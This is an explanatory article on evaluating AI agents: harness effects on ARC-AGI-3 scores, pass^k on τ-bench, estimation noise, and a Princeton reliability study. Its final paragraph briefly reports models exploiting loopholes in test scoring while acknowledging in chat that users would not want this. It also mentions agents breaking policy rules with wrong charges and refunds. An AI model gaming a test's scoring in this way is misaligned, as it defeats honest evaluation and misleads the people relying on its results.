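| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

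With the Standard harness, the effort setting matters a great deal, although Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort. With the Provider Adapter, all six scores are within about 3 points of each other. The technology site TNW notes in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

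Astra scored better with the Provider Adapter, and ARC Prize found that those runs also used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast on the combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved with both harnesses.

OpenAI had explained the likely reason two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which concerns an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model kept only its past moves and brief notes, so it had to work out the game again at each step. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the history instead of dropping messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens.

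The launch table for Astra mixes scores from two harnesses. Astra scored 99.9% in OpenAI's own harness, as noted in a footnote, while GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% and Claude Opus 5's 30.2% came from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large lead.

It is less clear how another company's model would do with a more suitable harness. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a near-perfect score for Claude Opus 5 with Strands' own software. A vendor's test of its own product is weaker evidence than a test by ARC Prize, but the claim is a reason not to treat 30.2% as Opus 5's limit.

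### When the product works the same way

A company can defend a multi-attempt score by arguing that customers care about the answer they get, not how many attempts it took. This is a good defence if the product customers use makes the same number of attempts and chooses among them in the same way. Grok 4 Heavy meets that condition, so the defence works as long as xAI doesn't credit the score to the cheaper Grok 4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 84.8% on GPQA can't be defended this way, because Anthropic said parallel compute wasn't available in the released model.

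OpenAI similarly defends its ARC-AGI-3 harness on the grounds that ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, also keep the model's reasoning and condense long histories. The Provider Adapter score is more relevant to people who use those products, while a developer whose software discards the reasoning between steps can expect something closer to the Standard result. ARC Prize plans to report both, using the Standard harness to compare models under the same conditions and the Provider Adapter to show what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. OpenAI's defence therefore justifies publishing the 99.9% Provider Adapter score, but not comparing it with a rival's 30.2% on the Standard harness.

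Even when the product is the same, the method of choosing among attempts has to work on the customer's own task. A vote can settle a mathematics question because the answers are numbers, but ten drafts of a legal memo won't match. Bad code repairs can be discarded only if the program has good regression tests, and many programs don't. Choosing among actions is harder still, because ten agents can't each try a different refund on a shopper's real account. The harness would have to give each agent a separate copy of the shop's database and then carry out only the chosen plan.

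The customer also pays for the attempts the system throws away. Ten attempts cost roughly ten times as much as one, plus the cost of choosing among them. If the attempts all run at once, the customer waits for the slowest one and then for the choice, but if they run one after another, the customer waits for each in turn.

Claude Sonnet 4 gained 7.5 points on SWE-bench Verified from parallel attempts. Anthropic didn't publish the number of attempts, but suppose it was eight, and that one attempt at a similar job costs $3. Eight attempts cost $24, which is $21 more than one, and solve 7.5 more jobs in every hundred. Each additional success therefore costs $21 / 0.075, or $280, before the cost of the scoring model. That could be cheap for a fault that has stopped a company from taking orders, but for a small bug it would usually make more sense to run the agent once and have a programmer deal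 with the failures.

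## Pass^k, the chance of succeeding every time

A shop that lets an agent handle refunds needs it to succeed every time, not just once in k attempts. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, it succeeds in all k independent attempts with probability p^k. Pass^k is the average of p^k over the benchmark's tasks.

Agents A and B both have an average success rate of 50%, but their pass^8 scores differ widely. Agent A always solves the same half of the tasks, so it scores 50%. Agent B has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt, so it scores 0.5^8, or 0.4%, although its pass@8 is 99.6%.

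Pass^k can't rise as k increases, because each further attempt is another chance to fail. It falls towards the share of tasks on which the agent never fails. Even a very high success rate gives a low pass^k if k is large enough. An agent with a p of 0.99 has a 92% chance of eight successes in a row, but only a 37% chance of a hundred.

### The tasks in τ-bench

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark from Sierra, which builds customer-service agents. It has 115 retail tasks, including the water bottle return described earlier, and 50 airline tasks. The airline's database holds 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and its policy is harder to follow than the shop's. For example, a customer may ask to change a basic economy ticket. The policy forbids this but allows cancellation for a limited time, so the agent should explain the rule and offer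 to cancel the booking and make a new one.

The model playing the customer works from a script that the agent can't see. The customer model sees the conversation but not the agent's database queries, so the agent has to put any information the customer needs in its messages. A run ends when the customer model signals that it has finished, or after 30 actions by the agent. The grader then checks the final database and the agent's messages.

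Yao and colleagues ran the agents at temperature 0 and the customer at temperature 1, so runs of the same task differed mainly in the customer's wording and the order in which the customer said things. An agent ready for real work should reach the same correct result each time, and pass^k measures the chance that it does so in all k runs.

### Estimating pass^k

For a task with n runs, of which c succeeded, the estimate is

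C(c, k) / C(n, k)

which is the share of all possible selections of k runs that contain only successes. If fewer than k runs succeeded, the estimate is zero. The formula is unbiased for the same reason as the one for pass@k: any k of the runs are k independent attempts, which all succeed with probability p^k.

In the earlier example of five runs with successes on runs 2 and 4, only one of the ten possible pairs contains two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.1. Estimating p as 2/5 and squaring it gives 0.16 instead. Milletarì and Kundu explain that this method gives estimates that are too high on average because it can count the same successful run twice.

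The error is large when there are few runs. Suppose an agent's true success rate on a task is 70%, so its chance of three successes in a row is 34.3%. If an evaluator runs the task three times and cubes the observed success rate, the result will average 48.1% over many repetitions. The same shortcut makes estimates of pass@k too low on average, so using it for both measures would tend to make an agent look less capable and more reliable than it is.

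### GPT-4o's results in 2024

The best model in the original study, OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored 61.2% on the retail tasks and 35.2% on the airline tasks with one run per task, but its retail pass^8 was below 25%. These results are more than two years old, and newer models score much higher.

Yao and colleagues also read one GPT-4o run for each of the 115 retail tasks. Forty runs had failed, four of them because of a typo or an ambiguity in the customer's script. In 12 of the other 36, the agent called a function with a wrong detail, such as the wrong item number. In nine it made a wrong decision about what to do, in eight it gave the customer wrong or incomplete information, and in seven it dealt with only part of the request.

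The drop from 61% to under 25% reflects GPT-4o's inconsistency on many tasks, but its failures must have been concentrated in some of the tasks, while it succeeded on others nearly every time. If it had had a 61% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been 0.61^8, or about 2%, which is less than a tenth of the actual figure.

The two scores don't show exactly how GPT-4o's success rates varied from task to task. It might have solved 24% of the tasks every time and the rest about half the time. It might also have had a 90% success rate on 56% of the tasks and a 24% success rate on the others. Both patterns give an average of about 61% and a pass^8 of about 24%. A shop could use an agent with the first pattern unsupervised for about a quarter of its requests, if it knew which quarter, but an agent with the second pattern would fail some of the time on every task. The next section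 describes how to tell such cases apart.

The leaderboard Yao and colleagues published with their code shows the same pattern on the airline tasks. The table compares two models' pass^k scores from that leaderboard with the scores they would have had if each model's success rate were the same on every task.

| k | GPT-4o | GPT-4o if uniform | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet if uniform |
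|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.0% | 42.0% | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| 2 | 27.3% | 17.6% | 32.6% | 21.2% |
| 3 | 22.0% | 7.4% | 26.3% | 9.7% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 3.1% | 22.5% | 4.5% |

Dividing each score by the one above it gives the chance that an agent will succeed again on a randomly chosen task if it has succeeded every time so far. For GPT-4o this chance was 42% on the first run, 65% after one success, 81% after two and 91% after three. The chance rises because a task the agent has already solved several times is more likely to be one it usually solves. Each run started afresh, so the agent wasn't learning from its earlier successes.

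### Upper and lower limits

A published average success rate sets limits on pass^k. If the average is m, then pass^k is at least m^k and at most m.

For the lower limit, consider the curve x^k for x between 0 and 1. It bends upwards, so it never falls below the straight line that touches it at m. For every task, this means that

p^k ≥ m^k + k·m^(k−1)·(p − m)

Averaging both sides over the tasks removes the last term, because m is the average of p and so p − m averages to zero. This leaves pass^k ≥ m^k. For k above 1, the two sides are equal only if p is the same on every task, as it is for Agent B. When k is 2, the difference between them is the variance of p across tasks.

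The upper limit holds because p is at most 1, so p^k is never more than p. Pass^k reaches this limit only if every p is 0 or 1, as for Agent A. Given GPT-4o's average success rate on retail tasks, its pass^8 there could therefore have been anywhere from 2% to 61%.

The lower limit, m^8, is also the chance that the agent correctly handles eight customers who each bring a different request, drawn at random from the benchmark. For GPT-4o on the retail tasks, that chance is about 2%. Its pass^8 of nearly 25% applies to eight customers who all make the same request. Agent A has a pass^8 of 50%, but its chance of handling eight random requests correctly is 0.4%, the same as Agent B's.

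### Eight successes in ten runs

Evaluators can easily misread an estimate of pass^k when k is close to the number of runs. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that tests agents on simulated customers with different personalities. The paper illustrates pass^k with an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, calculates a pass^8 of 2.2%, and concludes that there is only a 2.2% chance that eight users in a row will all be served well.

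The calculation is correct, because only one of the 45 ways to choose eight runs from the ten leaves out both failures, which gives 2.2%. But an agent with a true success rate of 80% has a 16.8% chance (0.8^8) of succeeding eight times in a row, more than seven times as high.

Both figures can be right because 2.2% is an estimate from one experiment, and such estimates vary enormously. If an evaluator ran this 80% agent ten times and estimated pass^8, these would be the possible results:

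| Successes in ten runs | Chance of this result | Estimate of pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | 32% | 0% |
| 8 | 30% | 2.2% |
| 9 | 27% | 20% |
| 10 | 11% | 100% |

The estimates average 16.8%, as expected from an unbiased formula, but their standard deviation is 30 percentage points. Milletarì and Kundu derive a formula for the variance, which depends on how many runs two selections have in common. Any two selections of eight from ten share at least six runs, so the 45 selections tend to succeed or fail together. With 100 runs, two selections of eight would usually share one run or none, and the standard deviation would fall to about 7 points.

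Ten runs also give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If eight succeed, a standard 95% confidence interval for the rate goes from about 49% to 94%. The chance of eight successes in a row is the rate raised to the eighth power, so its interval goes from about 0.3% to 63%. An evaluator with only ten runs should report that range or choose a smaller k.

The noise also affects the experiment that Agarwal and colleagues ran on a customer-support agent built on GPT-5.2. They ran each combination of task and personality 16 times. On the task of checking whether a customer was eligible for a refund, success rates ranged from 0.88 to 0.94 across personalities, and pass^8 ranged from 0.23 to 0.50. Those success rates correspond to 14 and 15 successes out of 16, so a single run accounts for the whole difference between the best and worst pass^8. These results don't show that the agent serves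 one personality twice as reliably as another.

If exactly one of n runs fails, the estimate of pass^k is 1 − k/n. One failure in 16 runs halves the estimate of pass^8, and one failure in eight runs reduces it to zero. A single failure matters less to the estimate for a whole benchmark, which averages over many tasks. If an agent had an 80% success rate on each of the 115 retail tasks and ran each one ten times, the standard deviation of its overall pass^8 estimate would be about 3 percentage points.

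### The agent with 97% and 34%

Explanations of pass^k often use the example of an agent with a pass@3 of 97% and a pass^3 of 34%. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, 2026) attributes these figures to "empirical testing" and uses the gap of 63 percentage points as evidence that companies overestimate their agents' reliability.

The source they cite appears to be Digital Applied's *Building an AI Agent Evaluation Pipeline* (June 2026), a guide that presents both figures as results "for the same agent". *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (March 2025), a blog post, had already calculated them for an imaginary agent that rebooks flights and succeeds 70% of the time. The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%, and the chance that all three succeed is 0.7³, or 34.3%. Digital Applied may have taken the figures from that post or a similar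 one, since any example with a 70% success rate and three attempts gives the same results.

The figures therefore come from arithmetic and didn't require testing an agent. A real test would be unlikely to produce them, because the agent would need almost exactly the same success rate on every task. An agent that always solved the same 70% of tasks and always failed the rest would score 70% on both measures. When a published pass^k is exactly the average success rate raised to the power k, someone probably calculated it from the average.

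Wattamwar and colleagues propose a standard protocol for connecting agents to tests. They want test software to run each task several times and report both measures with confidence intervals, which would improve on most published results. They acknowledge that they haven't yet evaluated the protocol in a controlled study.

They argue that pass^k is the right measure for agents in real use because people expect those agents to succeed on the first attempt. That reason is mistaken, because the chance of success on the first attempt is p, which is 70% in this example. A traveler who asks the agent to rebook one flight has a 70% chance of success, and the 34% applies only to someone who needs three rebookings to all go right.

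*Pass@k vs Pass^k* makes a similar mistake when it recommends pass^k for estimating how many requests will need a human. The expected number depends only on the average success rate. If the agent succeeds 70% of the time, an airline with 1,000 requests a day should expect about 300 failures, whether they are spread evenly over all kinds of request or concentrated in a few. The airline can use pass^k to judge whether it might be able to identify the difficult kinds and send them straight to its staff.

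### Objections to pass^k

One complaint about pass^k is that it mixes ability with consistency. An agent that fails every task on every run is perfectly consistent, but its pass^k is zero. An agent with a p of 0.95 on every task has a pass^8 of 66%, which is higher than Agent A's 50%, even though Agent A's results never vary. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a leaderboard from a Princeton University research group, therefore scores consistency separately. The least accurate of its 13 agents, which solved 21.3% of the tasks, had the highest score for reaching the same outcome on repeated runs, because it was mostly failing the same tasks each time.

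A shop choosing an agent can reasonably use a score that combines ability and consistency, because its customers need both. A developer who wants to improve the agent needs to separate the two, since an agent that can't do a task needs different work from one that does it only sometimes. Publishing the average success rate alongside pass^k partly separates them.

The choice of k can decide which agent ranks first, but it is also arbitrary, since nothing about a shop or an airline makes eight the natural number of attempts. An agent with a p of 0.9 on every task beats Agent A by 90% to 50% on single runs and is still slightly ahead at k = 6, with 53%. At k = 7 it scores 48% and falls behind. It is best to publish the score for several values of k, as the original τ-bench leaderboard did for k from 1 to 4. A company that knows how often the same request comes up can then choose the value that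 fits.

Some of the variation between runs comes from the simulated customer, but pass^k attributes all of it to the agent. This is fair when the customer only words a request differently, since real customers do that too, but not when the customer model makes a mistake, such as leaving out a request that was in its script.

Such mistakes are common. According to the Systems Analysis wiki's article on τ-bench, researchers working on the benchmark's successor, τ²-bench, checked by hand 100 airline and 50 retail conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both agent and customer. They found that the simulated customer made at least one error in 47% of the airline conversations and 40% of the retail ones. Most of the errors were harmless, but 13% of the airline conversations and 12% of the retail ones contained one serious enough to affect whether the task could be completed.

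Errors at those rates could lower pass^8 a great deal. If the customer model ruined 13% of the runs of every task, an agent that never made a mistake would have an average success rate of 87% and a pass^8 of 0.87^8, or 33%. If it instead ruined every run of the same 13% of tasks, the agent's pass^8 would be 87%. The effect for GPT-4.1 as the customer probably lies in between, because some scripts are harder to follow than others. Anyone comparing agents on pass^k should check that the same model played the customer for all of them.

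#### Faulty airline tasks

The most serious problem with the old airline scores is that many of the tasks had errors. Princeton HAL lists 24 of the 50 tasks as having known faults in the grading or the task description, and its leaderboard for the other 26, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, describes those faults. Some expected answers contained the wrong passenger details. Others required the agent to break the airline's policy, for instance by canceling a flight that the policy said it couldn't cancel. Some descriptions were ambiguous, and some tasks were impossible because they involved dates that had already passed.

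The highest accuracy was 58.8% on all 50 tasks and 83.1% on the clean 26. An agent that solved every clean task and none of the faulty ones would score 52% on the full set, so the agent that reached 58.8% must have passed some of the faulty tasks. It may have passed some of those by matching an answer key that conflicted with the policy.

The effect of a faulty task on pass^k depends on the fault. An impossible task has a p of zero, so it lowers the average success rate and pass^k by the same amount. An ambiguous task lowers pass^k more than it lowers the average. If a description allows two reasonable outcomes and the grader accepts only one, a good agent may pick the accepted outcome half the time. Its average score on that task is then 0.5, but its pass^8 is only about 0.004. A low pass^8 can therefore reflect unclear instructions as well as an unreliable agent.

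### From τ-bench to τ³-bench

Sierra released τ²-bench in June 2025, adding a telecom domain in which the customer can also use tools. Only the agent could act in the original benchmark. *MUA-RL* (2025) notes that technical support often requires both sides to do something. In a telecom task, the agent can change the customer's account but not the settings on their phone, so it may have to talk them through switching off airplane mode. The simulated customer then does this with its own functions. The researchers combined basic faults and repairs into 2,285 possible problems and selected 114 as tasks.

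The next version, τ³-bench, came out in March 2026. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* announcement (2026) describes two new tests. One uses spoken conversations with background noise and interruptions. The other is set in a bank, where the agent has to search 698 internal documents for the rules and sometimes the functions it needs. For a disputed payment, it might have to find the right policy, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order. The text version has 375 tasks in four domains, according to Harbor's *tau3-bench* (2026).

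Sierra also corrected many of the old tasks, with contributions from Amazon, Anthropic and others. According to the Systems Analysis wiki, it fixed 27 airline tasks and 26 retail tasks, including a retail task that had asked the agent to exchange an item for an identical one. When Sierra retested the same models, their average success rates rose by about 14 to 20 percentage points on the airline tasks, while the changes on retail tasks ranged from a small fall to a rise of about 5.5 points. Airline scores from 2024 or 2025 therefore can't be compared with those from τ³-bench, because an apparent improvement of 15 points may be due entirely to the corrected tasks.

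Scores now differ widely between domains. LLM Reference's *tau-bench* leaderboard has a top telecom score of 95.3%, from June 2026. It also lists results that the German company Aleph Alpha published for its model Kolibri-1, as of October 2026: 94.7% on telecom, 76.7% on airline, 69.9% on retail and 38.1% on the banking tasks. Aleph Alpha used its own evaluation software, and the site doesn't record what software produced the 95.3% score.

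The banking tasks are much harder. In Sierra's announcement, the best model, GPT-5.2, solved about 25% of them, and only 40% when given exactly the documents it needed. Victor Barres, the τ²-bench paper's first author, wrote on his news page in May 2026 that the best score had risen to 37.4%.

Pass^k has become less prominent in the reporting of these results, and model comparisons now mostly use the benchmark that introduced it as an ordinary accuracy test. Barres gives the banking scores as pass^1, which is the average success rate, and Aleph Alpha's results are also single figures. Sierra's software can still run each task several times, and Sierra mentions in its announcement that some models with lower scores were "much more consistent across repeated trials".

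Readers can still use the limits on pass^k to find the range of values that such a score allows. Kolibri-1 averages 94.7% on the telecom tasks, so its pass^4 there must be between 80% and 94.7%. This means the agent is fairly reliable on most of those tasks, however its failures are distributed. Its average of 38.1% on the banking tasks allows a pass^4 anywhere from 2% to 38.1%.

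## Whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time

Agents A and B each fail half the time, but a shop would handle their failures differently. Agent A always fails on the same requests, so retrying them is pointless. If the shop can identify those kinds of requests by testing, it can send them to its staff and leave the agent with work it never gets wrong.

Agent B might fail on any request, so the shop can't sort out in advance the ones it will fail on. But a second attempt works half the time, so if the shop can recognize and undo a failure, one retry raises the success rate from 50% to 75%.

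Agent A's pattern is an advantage only if the shop can recognize in advance the requests that Agent A will fail on. Customers keep bringing requests that weren't in the benchmark, so the shop needs some visible feature that the failures share, such as a discount code on the order. If the requests Agent A can't handle look just like the ones it can, the shop can't predict its failures any better than Agent B's.

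### Splitting the variance

Suppose an evaluator picks a task at random, runs the agent once, and records 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the agent's average success rate is m, the variance of this result is m(1 − m). It has two parts:

m(1 − m) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]

Here E means the average over tasks. The first part, Var(p), is the variance between tasks, which is large when the agent does much better on some tasks than on others. The second part is the variance within tasks, which is large when repeated runs of the same task often end differently. The equation follows from writing m − m² as (E[p²] − m²) + (m − E[p²]). The first bracket is Var(p), and the second is E[p(1 − p)], because m is the average of p.

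The total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for both agents. Agent A's p is always 0 or 1, so p(1 − p) is zero on every task and all of the variance is between tasks. Agent B's p is 0.5 on every task, so Var(p) is zero and all of the variance is within tasks.

Two runs of the same task end differently with probability 2p(1 − p). For a randomly chosen task, the probability is therefore twice the within-task variance. It is zero for Agent A and 50% for Agent B.

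The split is easy to calculate from a leaderboard that includes pass^2. Pass^2 is the average of p², so the within-task variance is the average success rate minus pass^2. For GPT-4o on the original τ-bench airline tasks, this is 0.420 − 0.273 = 0.147, about 60% of the total variance of 0.244. Two runs of the same task would have had different outcomes about 29% of the time. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the within-task share was about 54%, so neither model was much like Agent A or Agent B.

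An evaluator who has the results of individual runs can estimate p(1 − p) for a task with n runs and c successes as

c(n − c) / (n(n − 1))

and then average over the tasks. Using c/n in place of p gives an estimate that is too low on average, by 20% with five runs. One run per task isn't enough to estimate the split at all, which is a serious limitation of most published scores.

The split between within-task and between-task variance also depends on what counts as the same task. If an agent handles one of a simulated customer's wordings well and another badly, the difference counts as within-task variance, unless the evaluator treats each wording as a separate task. A user who works out which wordings cause trouble can avoid some failures that look random on a leaderboard.

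### The claim that models always or never succeed

Beth Barnes, who founded METR, has claimed that the models in METR's data behave much like Agent A. On the Machine Learning Street Talk podcast episode *The AI Models Smart Enough to Know They're Cheating* (2026), she said that on almost all tasks, models "either succeed every time or fail every time", but that they are unreliable on some.

MindStudio's *AI Benchmarks Are Broken* credits this observation to Barnes's colleague David Rein, who took part in the same interview. The edited transcript, The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, attributes it to Barnes in both the opening clip and the full discussion.

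If Barnes is right, a 50% success rate at a given task length mostly means that the model can do about half the tasks of that length, not that it has an even chance on each one. She argues that users can often predict success better than length alone would suggest, because they know more about their task than how long it takes and will choose tasks they expect the model to manage.

Barnes cites as evidence METR's graph of success against task length, on which a model completes nearly all short tasks and very few long ones. This supports her claim at the two ends of the graph. If a model succeeds in 95% of runs at some length, the within-task variance there can't be more than 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. In the middle, where the average is 50%, the variance could be anything from zero to 0.25. Agents A and B would produce the same point on this graph, so only the results for individual tasks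 can show which one a model resembles at lengths where it succeeds about half the time.

Comparisons between models give Barnes's claim some indirect support. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a 2025 interview, the host observes that models from GPT-4 onwards tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Purely random failures wouldn't coincide like this, so some of the variance must come from differences between tasks. But every model does worse on longer tasks, which would produce some correlation by itself, and Rein couldn't rule out that METR's test setup had contributed to the pattern.

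### Mixed results on customer-service tasks

Repeated runs on customer-service tasks don't fit the claim that an agent fails on the same tasks each time. Princeton University's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a results page for the 26 airline tasks without known faults, lists outcome consistency scores between 0.31 and 0.77 for 13 agents. These scores appear to be the share of tasks on which all of an agent's runs ended the same way, because each one equals a whole number of 26ths to two decimal places (0.77 is 20/26, for example).

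On that reading, the most consistent agent had mixed results on 6 of the 26 tasks, and the least consistent had mixed results on 18. Across all 13 agents, 48% of agent-task pairs had mixed results.

The table gives the results for five of the agents, with an estimate of how much of the variance was within tasks. The estimate is a range because the page doesn't give the number of successes on each task. With five runs, the estimate of p(1 − p) for a mixed task is 0.2 if the agent succeeded one or four times, and 0.3 if it succeeded two or three times.

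| Average success rate | Tasks with the same result every time | Tasks with mixed results | Within-task share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83.1% | 20 | 6 | 33–49% |
| 80.8% | 17 | 9 | 45–67% |
| 78.5% | 13 | 13 | 59–89% |
| 65.4% | 8 | 18 | 61–92% |
| 59.2% | 17 | 9 | 29–43% |

The agents that averaged 80.8% and 78.5% would look almost equal in a table of average scores, but the second had mixed results on four more tasks than the first. With only 26 tasks, some of that difference could be chance. The agent that averaged 59.2% is more like Agent A, since most of its variance was between tasks.

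### Possible reasons for the conflict

The range of difficulty probably explains much of the difference. METR's tasks take people from a few seconds to about 15 hours, so most are far too easy or far too hard for any given model. Even a model whose success rate declines gradually with task length would pass nearly every run of the shortest tasks and fail nearly every run of the longest. The airline tasks are all single customer-service conversations, and a larger share of them may be of a difficulty where an agent passes on some runs and fails on others.

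Simulated users may also add variation that METR's tasks don't have. Those tasks are self-contained and none involves an exchange with a person (METR, 2026), so the agent gets the same instructions on every run, unlike the airline agent.

Another difference is how easily an agent can recover from a mistake. An agent that writes a program can often run it, see the error and fix it, which raises p towards 1 on tasks within its ability. An airline agent that cancels the wrong booking may be unable to restore it. Programming agents don't always recover, though, as the failed Django run in Bjarnason and colleagues' study shows.

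Under strict grading, small slips can make an agent pass a task on some runs and fail it on others. If a task has ten requirements and the agent meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all ten in only about 60% of runs. It would almost always pass if the grader required only eight or more.

The number of runs matters too, because each extra run is another chance for an agent's results to differ. An agent with a p of 0.95 gets the same result on every run about 77% of the time with five runs, 66% with eight, and 36% with twenty. The host of the interview with Barnes put METR's number at about eight runs per task. That is more than the five in the Princeton tests, so the number of runs can't explain why METR would see fewer mixed results.

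Part of the disagreement may be about what "basically always" means. Barnes also said that a model "basically always succeeds or basically always fails" on tasks of a given length, and a 95% success rate could fit that description. A shop that handles thousands of refunds would still notice the 5% that fail. Her claim may be roughly right for METR's software tasks, but the airline results are a good reason not to assume it for other work.

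### The Princeton study of agent reliability

The Princeton results page is part of a project by Rabanser and colleagues to measure reliability separately from average success. They looked at how industries such as aviation and nuclear power assess their systems, then chose twelve metrics in four groups. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher scores are better.

| Group | Metric | What it measures |
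|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Types of action | Whether the runs use the same kinds of action in similar proportions |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Whether the runs take those actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | Whether cost, time and similar quantities stay the same |
| Robustness | Faults | How well the success rate holds up when tools fail |
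| Robustness | Environment | How well it holds up when data formats and tool details change |
| Robustness | Prompt | How well it holds up when the instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | How close stated confidence is to the actual result |
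| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks on which the agent breaks no rules |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur |

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers used the 26 clean airline tasks and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of research questions that require browsing the web and working with files. They ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model supported it. They also tested five rewordings of each task, made tools fail with 20% probability, and changed details such as date formats. A language model checked the run records for broken rules.

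Their overall reliability score averages the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score for predictability. They keep safety separate because an average could hide a rare but catastrophic action.

#### How they calculate outcome consistency

The paper's outcome consistency score is the average of (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the observed success rate on each task. A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds or fails in all five runs, 0.36 if one run differs from the rest, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. The scores on the results page look like simple shares of tasks, perhaps because readers had found a mistake in the calculation given in an earlier version of the paper.

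The score is 1 minus four times the within-task variance, p(1 − p), because (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p). With enough runs, Agent A would score 1 and Agent B would score 0. With five runs, Agent B would average 0.2, because the formula uses the observed success rate without correcting for the small number of runs.

Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of accuracy, but outcome consistency is only partly independent of it. Within-task variance can't exceed m(1 − m), where m is the agent's average success rate, so outcome consistency can't be lower than (2m − 1)². An agent that succeeds 90% of the time must score at least 0.64, and one that succeeds 15% of the time must score at least 0.49. The score is most informative for agents with averages near 50%, where it can take any value from 0 to 1.

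#### What the study found

Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and the newest ones weren't reliably better on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can approach a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. Another possible reason is that weaker models mostly fail the same tasks every time.

Agents mostly chose similar kinds of action on each run but took them in different orders. Their use of computing resources varied widely, especially on GAIA. Most models handled failing tools and changed data formats well, but several did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Recent models broke fewer rules on the airline tasks, where wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

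The researchers acknowledge that the temperature setting probably made the agents look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use. They also tested only one harness per benchmark, so a different harness could change the results.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA.

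The speeds at which the two scores improve are hard to compare because the scores use different scales. An agent that always states 50% confidence, and so gives no information about its results, still gets a Brier score of 0.75. The overall reliability score therefore has less room to rise than accuracy does. Among the 13 agents on the Princeton results page, overall reliability is closely correlated with accuracy, at about 0.92. It rises from 0.69 for an agent with an average accuracy of 32.1% to 0.88 for the one with 83.1%.

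Outcome consistency correlates much less closely with accuracy, at about 0.25 for the same agents. This better supports the researchers' main point that a more accurate agent doesn't necessarily get the same result each time.

### Whether agents know when they have failed

Nobody can predict a random failure before a run starts, so the best possible forecast for a task is its p. The average squared error of that forecast is p(1 − p), the within-task variance, and no forecast made in advance can have a lower average. A perfect forecaster would make no errors with Agent A but could do no better than forecasting 50% every time with Agent B.

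The airline agent averages 78.5%, and forecasting that average for every task gives an error of about 0.17. Within-task variance accounts for between 0.10 and 0.15 of that error, so even knowing each task's exact success probability p would remove less than half of it.

After a run, an agent has more evidence of whether it succeeded, because it may have seen an error message or an unhappy customer. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after it finished, with the full record of the run still in its context. They chose this method because ordinary users can apply it without access to a model's internal workings.

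To measure calibration, they grouped runs by stated confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its success rate. If an agent reports 80% confidence on each of 100 runs and succeeds on 80, it is well calibrated at that level.

Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Suppose an agent gives confidences of 90, 80 and 60 to three successes, and 70 and 50 to two failures. The success has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs of a success and a failure, so the score is 5/6, or 0.83. Assigning confidences at random would score about 0.5.

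The Brier score combines the two. It is 1 minus the average squared gap between the agent's confidence, written as a fraction, and the result. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.79, but its confidence doesn't show which runs to check. An agent with the same success rate that reports 95% when it succeeds and 30% when it fails is less well calibrated, but it scores 0.97, and a user could catch every failure by checking the low-confidence runs.

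Calibration has clearly improved. Earlier models often gave high confidence to runs that had failed, while recent ones, especially Claude models, report confidence much closer to their success rates. Some of the apparent overconfidence on the original airline tasks came from errors in the benchmark's answer key, which could mark a correct and confident agent wrong.

Discrimination, the ability to tell successes from failures, has improved on the airline tasks but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than earlier ones. The customer's replies may alert the airline agent to a mistake, while a GAIA agent that has found a plausible but false answer on the web gets no such feedback. On tasks like GAIA's, a recent model may estimate its failure rate well without being able to tell which answers are wrong.

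These agents gave their confidence only after finishing, so even ratings that separate successes from failures well come too late for some jobs. A low rating can prompt someone to check a research report before using it, but it can't stop a refund that the agent has already paid.

A model may also correctly identify bad behavior in conversation and still engage in it during a task. In the interview transcribed by The Transcript Desk, Rein describes models that exploit loopholes in a test's scoring but correctly answer no when asked in a chat whether the user would want this.

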